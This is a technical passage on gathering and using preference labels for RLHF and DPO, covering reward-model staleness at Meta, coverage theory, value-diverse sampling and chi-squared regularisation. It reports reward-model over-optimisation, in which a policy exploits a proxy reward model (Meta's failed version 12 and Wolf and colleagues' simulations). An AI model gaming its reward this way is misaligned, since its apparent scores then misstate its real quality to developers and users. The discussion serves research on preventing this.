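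For Llama 2 (2023), Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, because Meta kept hiring annotators and they became faster with practice. More than half came from the last four weeks. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta also kept about 1.5 million comparisons from open-source datasets in the data mixture throughout.

Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of post-training. Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. A reward model can still learn annotators' preferences from an old pair, but DPO on that pair may only widen the margin between two responses that the policy no longer produces.

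### Meta's chat characters

The most detailed public record is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's conversational AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built these versions from Llama 3.1 70B between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, they sampled recent conversations, and annotators ranked alternative responses by how engaging they were. The team then trained new reward models and a new chat model, and tested the chat model for seven days on a random group of users.

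The team's target was engagement, which it measured by breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much those people used them). Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both. People used the characters more, but this doesn't show that the responses were more accurate or better for users.

The table shows how accurately four reward models predicted annotators' choices in conversations from existing logs. Each model was trained on every batch up to and including the one named in its row.

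| Newest batch in training | Tested on 23 September | Tested on 18 October | Tested on 18 November | Tested on 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was right 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 57.2% of the time on the October batch, dated 25 days later. The model trained on the October batch reached 72.1% on it, so the batch's difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. Adding the December batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2%, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.8 points on any older batch.

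Accuracy fell even closer to chance when annotators chatted with a character themselves and ranked its replies as they went. The September model scored 60.8% on its own batch of these conversations and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three batches.

The recovery in each new batch is only meaningful if the test pairs were not in the training data. Nie and colleagues say they kept evaluation conversations separate when they calculated win rates, but do not say so for this table. If the sets overlapped, memorisation would explain part of the recovery, but not the low accuracy on later batches.

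Changes in the policy are unlikely to be the only cause of such low accuracy. The gap of about 15 points is roughly three times the average that Le and colleagues found between unrelated public datasets. Over the same period at Meta, new traffic brought new prompts, the characters gained the ability to generate images, and the questions put to annotators changed. Nie and colleagues say they changed the guidelines as little as possible, and credit this consistency for the old and new batches working well together. But they did adjust the guidelines when one version of the model used too many emojis.

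The table therefore shows how quickly a reward model can become outdated in a changing product, but not how much of this is due to changes in the policy. The team could have measured that by generating answers to September's prompts with a later policy and asking annotators to judge the answers under September's guidelines.

### Fresh prompts as well as fresh responses

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues ran RL twice from the same checkpoint, once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The policy generated new responses in both runs, so the difference came from the prompts.

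In a long conversation, the prompt includes the model's own earlier replies, so a change in the policy changes its future prompts even if users behave the same way. For example, the team removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the policy gained nothing by using them. Its average emoji count still rose from 0.20 to 0.48 over 120 RL steps, apparently because it copied the style of earlier turns.

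Recent prompts might also have worked better because they matched what users wanted to talk about that month. Either way, collecting new responses to old prompts would have missed part of the shift.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 went wrong even though the team was regularly collecting new labels. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, from staff and contractors, the figure was only 43.7%. When the team tested version 12 on users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

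Nie and colleagues conclude that RL had pushed the policy to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They also watch for a wide gap between user and internal traffic. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

A coverage gap is a plausible explanation, though labels on version 12's own responses would have been a more direct test. Version 12 was also compared with an unusually strong predecessor, since version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%. The 65% limit is based on one failure in eight releases and on Meta's own reward models, so other developers should not copy it as is. They can more easily adopt the general idea of limiting how far the policy can move before annotators see its output again.

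### One annotator or three

Developers must also decide how many people judge each pair. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, then trained reward models on different selections of their labels. They tested the models on two sets, one with a single randomly chosen label for each pair and one with only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed.

| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
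|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training raised accuracy by about four points when measured on unanimous labels. It seemed to have almost no effect when measured on single labels, because noisy test labels shrink any measured difference.

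One label per training pair worked as well as unanimous labels, so a developer with a limited budget could pay for one label on each training pair and three on each test pair. Unanimous pairs are probably easier, though, so a reward model's score on them will overstate its accuracy on typical pairs. Nie and colleagues warn that training labels may need stricter agreement for factual tasks than for engagement.

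### Why each round can help the next

Kim and colleagues offer a theory of why repeated rounds work. A policy far from the best one rarely produces responses that reveal how to improve it, but even a poor first batch can bring it somewhat closer to the best one. Samples from the improved policy then cover the best policy's responses better, which makes the second batch more informative.

Let r be the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the best policy, π*. Let C(r) be the largest feature-coverage coefficient for π* when the data come from any policy within that distance. After one round with n labelled pairs, the new distance satisfies roughly

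r_new² ≤ a · C(r)/n

where a collects the other factors in the proof. C(r) is never more than e^(2r), so the following made-up example uses that value. It starts at a distance of 3, with a/n = 0.01, and treats the bound as if it were exact.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
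| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four batches had instead come from the starting policy, the coefficient would have stayed at 403, and the distance after four batches would have been 1.0. Reaching 0.12 would have taken about 265 batches.

Kim and colleagues prove that no cleverer use of the fixed data can avoid this cost in the worst case. For any method that learns only from n pairs sampled from the starting policy, the average KL divergence from π* is at least of the order of C/n, until it reaches a limit set by the number of features. To bring the distance down to ε, such a method needs a number of labels in proportion to

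C/ε²

whereas on-policy DPO needs a number in proportion to the larger of

R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

where R is the initial distance. Poor coverage multiplies the cost of precision when the data are fixed. In on-policy training, it mainly adds an initial cost.

These savings depend on a minimum batch size. If each batch in the example had 44% as many labels, the first round would increase the distance from 3.00 to 3.03, so the bound would no longer guarantee any improvement, however many rounds followed.

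### What the theory assumes

The proof assumes that annotators supply fresh labels in every round, that these labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and that the best policy's responses vary in every direction of feature space. It also relies on the same fixed features and weighted sums as feature coverage, which simplify how real language models work.

The theorem is also no guide to how many labels to buy. With 16 features and true rewards between −1 and 1, its minimum batch size is more than 700,000 times C. The useful result is how the required number of labels grows.

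Kim and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2, and three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3%, so the on-policy run needed two rounds to do better.

In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data stopped improving after one pass and then got worse. But the on-policy run had five times as many labelled pairs, so part of its advantage may have come from the extra data. Reward models supplied the labels in both experiments, so the results show that repeated sampling helps when a reward model can judge the new responses, but not how much new human labels would help.

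### Batch size and frequency

Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests making the early and late batches large and the middle ones smaller. The early batches need to be large because coverage is poor. By the last round coverage is good, but a large batch is still needed for precision. This schedule requires C to grow quickly with distance, and nobody has measured how quickly it grows for a real language model.

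Developers have used other schedules. Ziegler and colleagues collected three-quarters of their additional labels in the first half of training. Meta collected larger batches for Llama 2 every week, largely because it had more annotators. Neither team compared its schedule with an alternative, so the best way to distribute labels over rounds is unknown.

More frequent rounds keep the labels closer to the policy and increase the gain from collecting them, but they take more compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a standard method that retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points after each new set of labels, using all the data so far. With K equal batches, the reward models process K(K + 1)/2 batches of data in total, which is 10 for four rounds and 105 for 14. The paper's own algorithm avoids this repeated retraining by updating both models continuously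 as labels arrive.

A developer could spend less by labeling a few hundred policy samples every week and paying for a full batch only when the reward model's accuracy on them falls. Otherwise, training can continue on the existing labels. At Meta, reward model accuracy fell from about 72% to 57% within a month. About 160 pairs from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large.

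### Which old labels to keep

Old labels dilute the new ones, but this has a limited effect on coverage because the coverage ratio for the latest policy cannot exceed one divided by that policy's share of the labelled responses. Llama 2's last batch made up 18% of Meta's own comparisons. If the latest policy had written every response in that batch, and every batch had used the same prompts, the ratio would have been at most about 6. After 14 batches of equal size, the limit would be 14. Both limits are far smaller than the ratios that long responses can reach when the data contain none of the policy's own samples.

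Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choice in simulation. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter proxy reward models over four rounds, each of which added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move hundreds of nats from its starting point.

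In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the supervised model. By the fourth round, the reward stayed positive at that distance, whether the reward model was trained on all the data, on the newest batch alone, or on a mixture the size of one batch.

The result for the newest batch alone is good evidence for the coverage explanation. The reward model trained on that batch had as many labels as the first round's, and both policies started from the same supervised model. The improvement must therefore have come from which responses were labelled rather than how many. Wolf and colleagues ran this version with four random seeds, half as many as they used for each of the other versions.

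Keeping all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, this gave the reward model four times as much data. When the total stayed constant, a mixture of old and new labels was only slightly better than the newest labels alone. So most of the benefit of old labels in this experiment seems to come from their quantity. Old labels would be less useful, and could be harmful, if the guidelines had changed since they were collected, which never happens with a gold model.

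Responses from earlier models can also help preserve skills that the latest model has begun to lose. Meta fine-tuned the third RL version of Llama 2 only on the best samples from the second version, and the model became worse at writing rhymes. Including the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping old reward models instead of old labels. When the models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the newest one. At 160 million, averaging performed nearly as well as training one model on all the labels. This option may suit a developer who must delete old conversations but can keep the models trained on them.

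### Where to restart the policy

A new round of training can start from the supervised model or from the latest policy. Starting from the latest policy saves compute but preserves its faults. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover from over-optimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable.

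Part of the danger comes from the KL penalty. If every round uses the previous policy as its reference, the penalty limits each step but not the total distance. With an unchanged reward r and the exact optimum in every round, the policy after K rounds is

π_K(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(K r(x, y)/β)

so four rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.025. Kim and colleagues point out that the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. They recommend keeping the original model as the reference, or subtracting the reward that the policy has already learned.

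Restarting discards the previous round's tuning but keeps its labels, which usually cost more to replace than the tuning. As it trains, the restarted policy also produces responses typical of earlier rounds before it produces new ones, which is another reason to keep older labels in the reward model's training data.

### Harder comparisons

As models improve, annotators more often have to choose between two good responses. Over Llama 2's 14 batches of preference labels, the share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the clearest pairs but only 55% of the closest ones.

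Pairs of responses that are close in quality need many more labels than pairs with a clear winner. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, about 7 labels are enough for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. If only 55% prefer it, about 380 are needed. A reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs, so developers do not need 380 labels on each one, but the total number of labels needed to find small improvements still rises quickly.

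For both Llama models, Meta had different model variants write the two responses in a pair, which made the responses more varied. For Llama 3, it also discarded pairs in which annotators saw little difference. This removes noisy labels but also the comparisons that would teach a reward model to make fine distinctions. A developer who discards close pairs will use a smaller share of each new batch as the model improves. Another option is to choose more informative pairs before annotators see them.

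### Labels always trail the policy

Annotators can only judge responses from a policy that already exists, and the next round of training changes that policy. Suppose samples from the current policy make up 20% of the data for each prompt, and the next round makes some response five times as likely. That response can then be up to 25 times as likely under the updated policy as in the data. Smaller policy updates and a larger share of new labels reduce this ratio, but it stays above 1 as long as training keeps changing the policy.

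Wolf and colleagues found that, in every round, the distributions of proxy and gold rewards first became more similar during tuning, then diverged as the policy moved further from the supervised model. The divergence was fastest in the first round and still visible in the fourth. Average gold reward improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

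The final policy is therefore always the one with the fewest labels. Developers should collect a test batch from it before release, even if they do not plan another round of training. If the reward model does well on that batch, they have direct evidence about the model users will receive. If it does badly, they can use the batch as the first data for another round.

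## Choosing which responses annotators compare

Fresh samples from the latest policy cover the responses it already writes but not good responses that it rarely writes, and the bound on J(π*) − J(π̂) requires the data to cover both. For example, some people who write "I'm struggling with a loss" would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the policy nearly always gives secular answers, annotators will compare one secular answer with another, and more rounds of collection will not show who would have preferred an answer that draws on faith.

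The example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment dataset.

### A survey of 15,000 people

The researchers, most of them at Meta, first measured how much people's preferences vary. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four short responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four. One was its default answer, and it wrote the other three under instructions to reflect different values. The researchers selected these three by hand so that two took opposite sides on a value dimension and the third was balanced.

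Two dimensions from the World Values Survey accounted for 70% of the prompts. The first contrasts *traditional* values (religion, family, authority) with *secular-rational* ones (reason, individual choice). The second contrasts *survival* values (economic and physical security) with *self-expression* (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score was the average of their choices' scores. People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five countries had similar distributions.

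Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, nearly every model scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers found that only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest model score on each.

The figure leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The default usually leaned towards self-expression, so people in the survey were happier with ordinary model output than the 41% suggests. Leaving out those choices also makes individual scores noisy. An American saw about seven prompts per dimension, if the two dimensions were equally common, and fewer than three choices remained after the exclusion. If people chose at random among the other three responses, their scores would still have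 a standard deviation of about a quarter of the scale, so some of the apparent variety is due to chance. When the researchers put the default choices back, many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the traditional dimension remained balanced.

### Asking one model for four different responses

Annotators usually see at most four responses to a prompt, so the researchers checked how often a set of four contained at least one response of a given kind. With ordinary samples at a temperature of 1, on average 15% of sets contained a traditional response and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

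They then asked one model to write all four responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%, although neither dimension appears in the instruction.

Ordinary sampling would need about 23 independent samples per prompt to reach 60%, assuming each sample has the same probability p of being traditional. Under that assumption, a set of four includes at least one traditional response with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and 15% corresponds to a p of about 4%. The number of samples needed is probably higher, because traditional responses are likely to be concentrated on a few prompts.

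A developer might also get more varied responses by sampling in several languages and translating the results, since some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. The researchers suggest this method but did not test it.

### Why 21 models were not enough

The researchers used prompts from PRISM, whose responses came from 21 earlier models, to test whether using more models makes responses varied enough. They prepared three sets of responses: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. For each value, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that best expressed it. The researchers then trained models on those choices, and the same judge compared the trained models with their original versions. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised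 fine-tuning and DPO. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Value to learn | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

PRISM's responses helped teach traditional and survival values, but far less than negatively correlated samples from one model did. Its 21 models apparently shared most of their defaults, so their responses to a prompt seldom differed much along either dimension. When the judge found two responses equal, the label was arbitrary and carried no information about the value. In Movva and colleagues' terms, these values were barely measurable preferences in PRISM, regardless of who labelled the responses.

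The researchers found a similar pattern with other training methods, though not in every case. When they put examples of survival-oriented choices in the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt, negatively correlated samples gave a win rate of 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's responses. The reinforcement learning results are harder to interpret, because the researchers often needed a stronger KL penalty with the ordinary samples. Under a weak penalty, some models trained on PRISM's responses answered "no" to almost everything. The DPO runs in the table all used the same β, so comparing them is fairer.

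In this experiment, a model judged the responses instead of people. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, the judge matched the hand labels 86% of the time for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Its mistakes matter less than usual because the experiment tested whether training could teach a model the judge's own preferences. Training on ordinary samples mostly failed to do so, which is good evidence that the candidate responses were too similar.

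The evidence that negatively correlated sampling solves the problem is weaker, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked for diverse values and then tested two value dimensions. People also disagree about humour, bluntness, length and how much a chatbot should volunteer, and the experiment doesn't show that the same instruction would produce useful variety there.

### How the researchers built Community Alignment

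The released dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators began with prompts that Llama had written and translators had adapted, then wrote their own. At each of two to four turns, they chose among four responses based on personal opinion instead of a rubric. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see how much annotators disagree. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice.

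On the first turn, three of the four responses were negatively correlated samples and the fourth was an ordinary one. The policy that wrote the ordinary response supplied a quarter of the first-turn data, so none of its ordinary responses to those prompts can have a coverage ratio above 4. This limit doesn't apply to later turns because they contain no ordinary responses. A developer tuning a different model would need to add that model's own samples to get a similar limit.

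The dataset still has gaps in the subjects and people it covers. The instructions for the prewritten prompts excluded politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, where values may matter most, although annotators could raise these subjects themselves. Annotators had to know some English. People over 55 struggled with the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. The researchers recruited a second wave of annotators and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

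### Exploring uncertain responses

Negatively correlated sampling requires someone to decide what kind of variety to ask for. Exploration methods instead choose responses whose rewards are uncertain. A common version, called *optimism*, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward. Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 1, give or take 3. An optimistic sampler picks the unfamiliar one because its reward could be as high as 4. If annotators dislike it, the estimate stays low, the uncertainty shrinks, and the sampler returns to the familiar response.

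Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) builds a bonus of this kind into DPO. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give its guarantee. Over T steps, the policies' total shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

R e^(2R) √(C_cov · T)

where R is the largest possible reward. C_cov is the largest ratio that would remain if a single data distribution covered all the candidate policies as evenly as possible. The average shortfall therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

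Kim and colleagues object that many exploration methods require complex and often impractical calculations. They also cite proofs that, in the worst case, any method that starts from the reference policy, with or without exploration, needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient for the best policy. If the reference policy gives the only good response once in a million samples, annotators will need to judge about a million samples before they are likely to see it. Asking for diverse responses can avoid this limit, because a response that is very rare after the user's prompt alone may be common when the prompt also includes an instruction to vary the answers.

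### A two-round optimal design

A *G-optimal design*, a long-standing method in experimental design, uses the mix of measurements that minimizes the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. Kim and colleagues adapt it to preference data, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

In a made-up example, three responses to the message about a loss differ in a single feature, the amount of religious content.

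| Response | Feature | Probability under the policy | Probability in the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of faith | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Passing mention | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Religious answer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The uncertainty about a response is proportional to the squared distance between its feature value and the average, divided by the feature's variance in the data. For the religious answer, this ratio is 30 with samples from the policy and 1 with the design. A classical theorem shows that the lowest achievable maximum of this ratio over all responses equals the number of features, which is one here, so no other design could achieve a lower maximum.

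The sampler takes half of its pairs from the current policy and half from the design. How much a pair reveals about a feature's weight is roughly proportional to the squared difference in that feature between its two responses. This squared difference averages 0.059 for policy pairs, 0.5 for design pairs and 0.28 for an equal mixture. A developer using the mixture would need about a fifth as many labels as one using only policy pairs to reach the same precision. If the two rarer responses were ten times rarer still, the mixture would reduce the number of labels needed almost 40-fold.

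Developers run DPO on one batch of this mixture, replace the old policy's half with samples from the new policy, and run DPO again. In the first round, the design's half ensures that the new policy covers the best policy reasonably well. In the second round, the new policy's samples make the estimate precise. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed grows with the number of features but does not depend on the starting policy's coverage. An earlier exploration method by Xiong and colleagues needs about as many rounds as there are features and must recalculate its sampling policy after each round.

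The design never shows annotators the middle response in the example. If people like a passing mention of faith but dislike a sermon, the reward is not a weighted sum of this feature, and only the policy's half of the data could reveal that the assumption is wrong. The method also requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues' main experiments test repeated on-policy training, not this sampler. For now, the sampler's practical lesson is that comparisons are more informative when the two responses differ greatly in a feature that matters. Negatively correlated sampling is a crude way to get such pairs without any calculation.

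### Choosing samples with imperfect reward models

Developers often have other reward models available, such as one trained for another language or a simple measure of overlap with a reference summary. None of them matches human preferences exactly, but they can still suggest which responses to show annotators. Huang and colleagues base their method on a link between a policy's quality and its coverage. For policies whose log ratio to the reference policy is no larger than R/β, they prove that

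C ≤ 1 + κ · [J(π*) − J(π)]/β

where C is the mean ratio of the best policy to π, averaged over the best policy's responses. With x = e^(2R/β), the factor κ is (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − log x). A policy with a higher J therefore has a lower limit on C, which suggests collecting data from the best policy available.

The theorem gives a useful limit on C only when the KL penalty is strong. With R = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, the limit is 1.9 when β = 1, but about 485 million when β = 0.1, a common setting. Good policies may still cover the best one well at β = 0.1, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

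The practical version of the method uses win rates because they are easier to measure than J. In each round, it compares the responses each source favours with the current policy's own, and samples more often from the source with the highest win rate. If no source beats the current policy, it uses the policy's own samples. A low win rate can rule out a source with poor coverage, but a high one does not prove good coverage.

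Huang and colleagues tested this on news summaries with an 80-million-parameter model, using a larger reward model to simulate human labels. After three rounds, their policy beat one trained by ordinary iterated DPO in 54.0% of comparisons. It beat a policy that used only the worst source in 53.3% of comparisons and roughly tied with one that used only the best. With this method, developers therefore don't seem to need to know in advance which source is best, but the gains are small and the model is tiny by current standards.

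### Mixing the policy's responses with others

A developer can also combine the policy's own responses with responses from elsewhere. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested such mixtures on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy supplied only rejected responses, in 10% or 20% of the data. The researchers ran the test both with chosen responses that a reward model scored high and with ones it scored low. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

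| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| High-scoring | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| High-scoring | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Low-scoring | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low-scoring | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low-scoring | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

A small share of on-policy responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by almost 5 points when the chosen responses were good, but by only 2 when they were poor. Doubling the share brought no further gain, and truthfulness fell by about 2 points with the good chosen responses. The experiment does not show what happens when the policy also writes chosen responses, or when the on-policy share is much larger.

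Better chosen responses made a bigger difference than on-policy data. Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst available. Varying the rejected response moved the score by only 3 points when the chosen response was always the best available. Pan and colleagues also show that DPO with a small β is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and the current policy writes every rejected one. In practice, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8. On-policy responses used only as rejected responses therefore cannot take the policy far beyond the quality of the chosen ones.

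The paper links this to coverage with a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it is missing from the data. Real training can differ, since unseen responses gained probability in Song and colleagues' experiment with no shared features. But the data still provide DPO with no direct evidence about whether a missing response is good.

Preference pairs need contrast as well as good responses, as the Allen Institute for AI found with its open model *Olmo 3* (2025). The team tried to improve the preference data of the previous version, OLMo 2, by using stronger models to write the responses. The results were no better, probably because all the responses were good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. When the team selected pairs for contrast, the new data clearly outperformed the old. The team also added pairs from *delta learning*, which marks a stronger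 model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected without judging either. The two kinds of pair improved different skills, and combining them worked best.

This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that contrast matters little, but their pairs all had a clear difference in quality. Contrast probably matters up to a point, after which the quality of the chosen response matters more. The choice of models may matter less. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared different pairs of source models, and in several experiments benchmark scores changed by less than one percentage point on average.

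Selecting pairs for contrast can also introduce an unwanted difference in length. In a fifth of Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team controlled for length before DPO, and RL progressed more reliably from the resulting policy.

### Dividing the labels

Developers must divide a fixed number of labels between responses the policy already writes and responses it should be able to write. Labels on the first kind help stop the reward model from overrating patterns already common in the policy's responses, and teach it to rank the similar responses it will score during training. Labels on the second kind show whether the policy should change in ways its own samples would not suggest.

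Setting aside a modest share of comparisons for responses that would otherwise be missing only slightly reduces coverage of the other responses. For example, a policy might give religious answers 1% of the time when the best policy for some group of users would give them half the time.

| Labelled responses | Largest ratio for the current policy | Ratio for religious answers under the best policy |
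|---|---|---|
| All from the policy | 1 | 50 |
| 75% from the policy, 25% religious answers | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 75% from the policy, 25% split over 50 missing kinds | 1.3 | 40 |

The second row is a good tradeoff, but the third is hardly better than using the policy's samples alone. A developer therefore needs a short list of the kinds of response the policy's samples lack, and can't get it from those samples or the votes on them. The Community Alignment researchers took their list from earlier research on values. To check it, they recruited about 200 people in each country before the main survey and had them write the responses they would have liked to receive to four prompts.

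## Training on a fixed dataset without leaving it

Developers who can't buy more labels have to constrain training instead, so that the policy keeps producing responses similar enough to the labeled ones for those labels to be informative.

### What the KL penalty restrains

Developers usually use a KL penalty to keep the tuned model close to the dataset. In RL, the reward model scores the finished response, and the developer subtracts β log[π/π₀] at every token, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference policy assign to that token. Because the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, it can be inaccurate when that policy didn't write all the labelled responses. It can be too large for responses the dataset covers and too small for responses it doesn't.

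Suppose half the labelled responses came from a stronger model that opens 20% of its answers with a short summary, while the reference policy does so 0.1% of the time. About 10% of the labelled answers then open with a summary. If the tuned policy does so 20% of the time, its coverage ratio for these answers is only 2, but the penalty is about 5.3β for each one because the tuned policy produces them 200 times as often as the reference policy. Suppose also that the developers fine-tuned the reference policy again after collecting the labels, and it began to end half its answers with a follow-up question. The penalty does nothing to discourage this ending, even though no annotator has judged it.

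The penalty is also weak. With β = 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for making a response 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference model.

Dai and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold reward rose steadily only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. Their method kept improving at larger KL divergences. A limit on distance from the reference policy evidently did not match the region where their reward model was accurate.

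### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, by Huang and colleagues, replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with another function, φ(z) = z + log z:

L = −log σ( clip[ β φ(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β φ(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The clip limits the difference to the range from −2R to 2R. This loss corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL and chi-squared divergences, whereas DPO's corresponds to a KL penalty alone. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's mean ratio, the coefficient in single-policy concentrability. The KL term is included mainly to make the algebra behind DPO work.

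The reason for penalising C is that it limits how far reward error can grow. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error on the data, C* the mean ratio of some good policy π*, and Ĉ that of the tuned policy π̂. Leaving out the KL part, which changes only the constants, the shortfall in true reward satisfies

shortfall ≤ ε√C* + (β/2)(C* − Ĉ) + ε√Ĉ

The first term allows for the reward model underrating π*, and the last for its overrating π̂. The middle term holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π* on the penalised objective. Whatever the value of Ĉ, ε√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ is at most ε²/(2β). The tuned policy's own coverage therefore drops out:

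shortfall ≤ ε√C* + βC*/2 + ε²/(2β)

With ε = 0.1, C* = 4 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.4. A KL penalty can't cancel the last term in this way, because Ĉ can be very large while the KL divergence is small.

In the constructed example with four responses and 100 labelled pairs, the KL-regularised optimum gave the overrated response more than 99% of the time. With the same mistaken rewards and the same β of 0.05, the new optimum gives the overrated response 5% of the time and the well-covered response 95% of the time. The average true reward rises from 0.002 under the KL penalty alone to 0.47.

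The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the data, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimum, and that implicit rewards are bounded. It also requires β to be set according to C*, which is not known in advance. If β is chosen without knowing C*, the main term of the bound grows with C* instead of √C*.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

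| β | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
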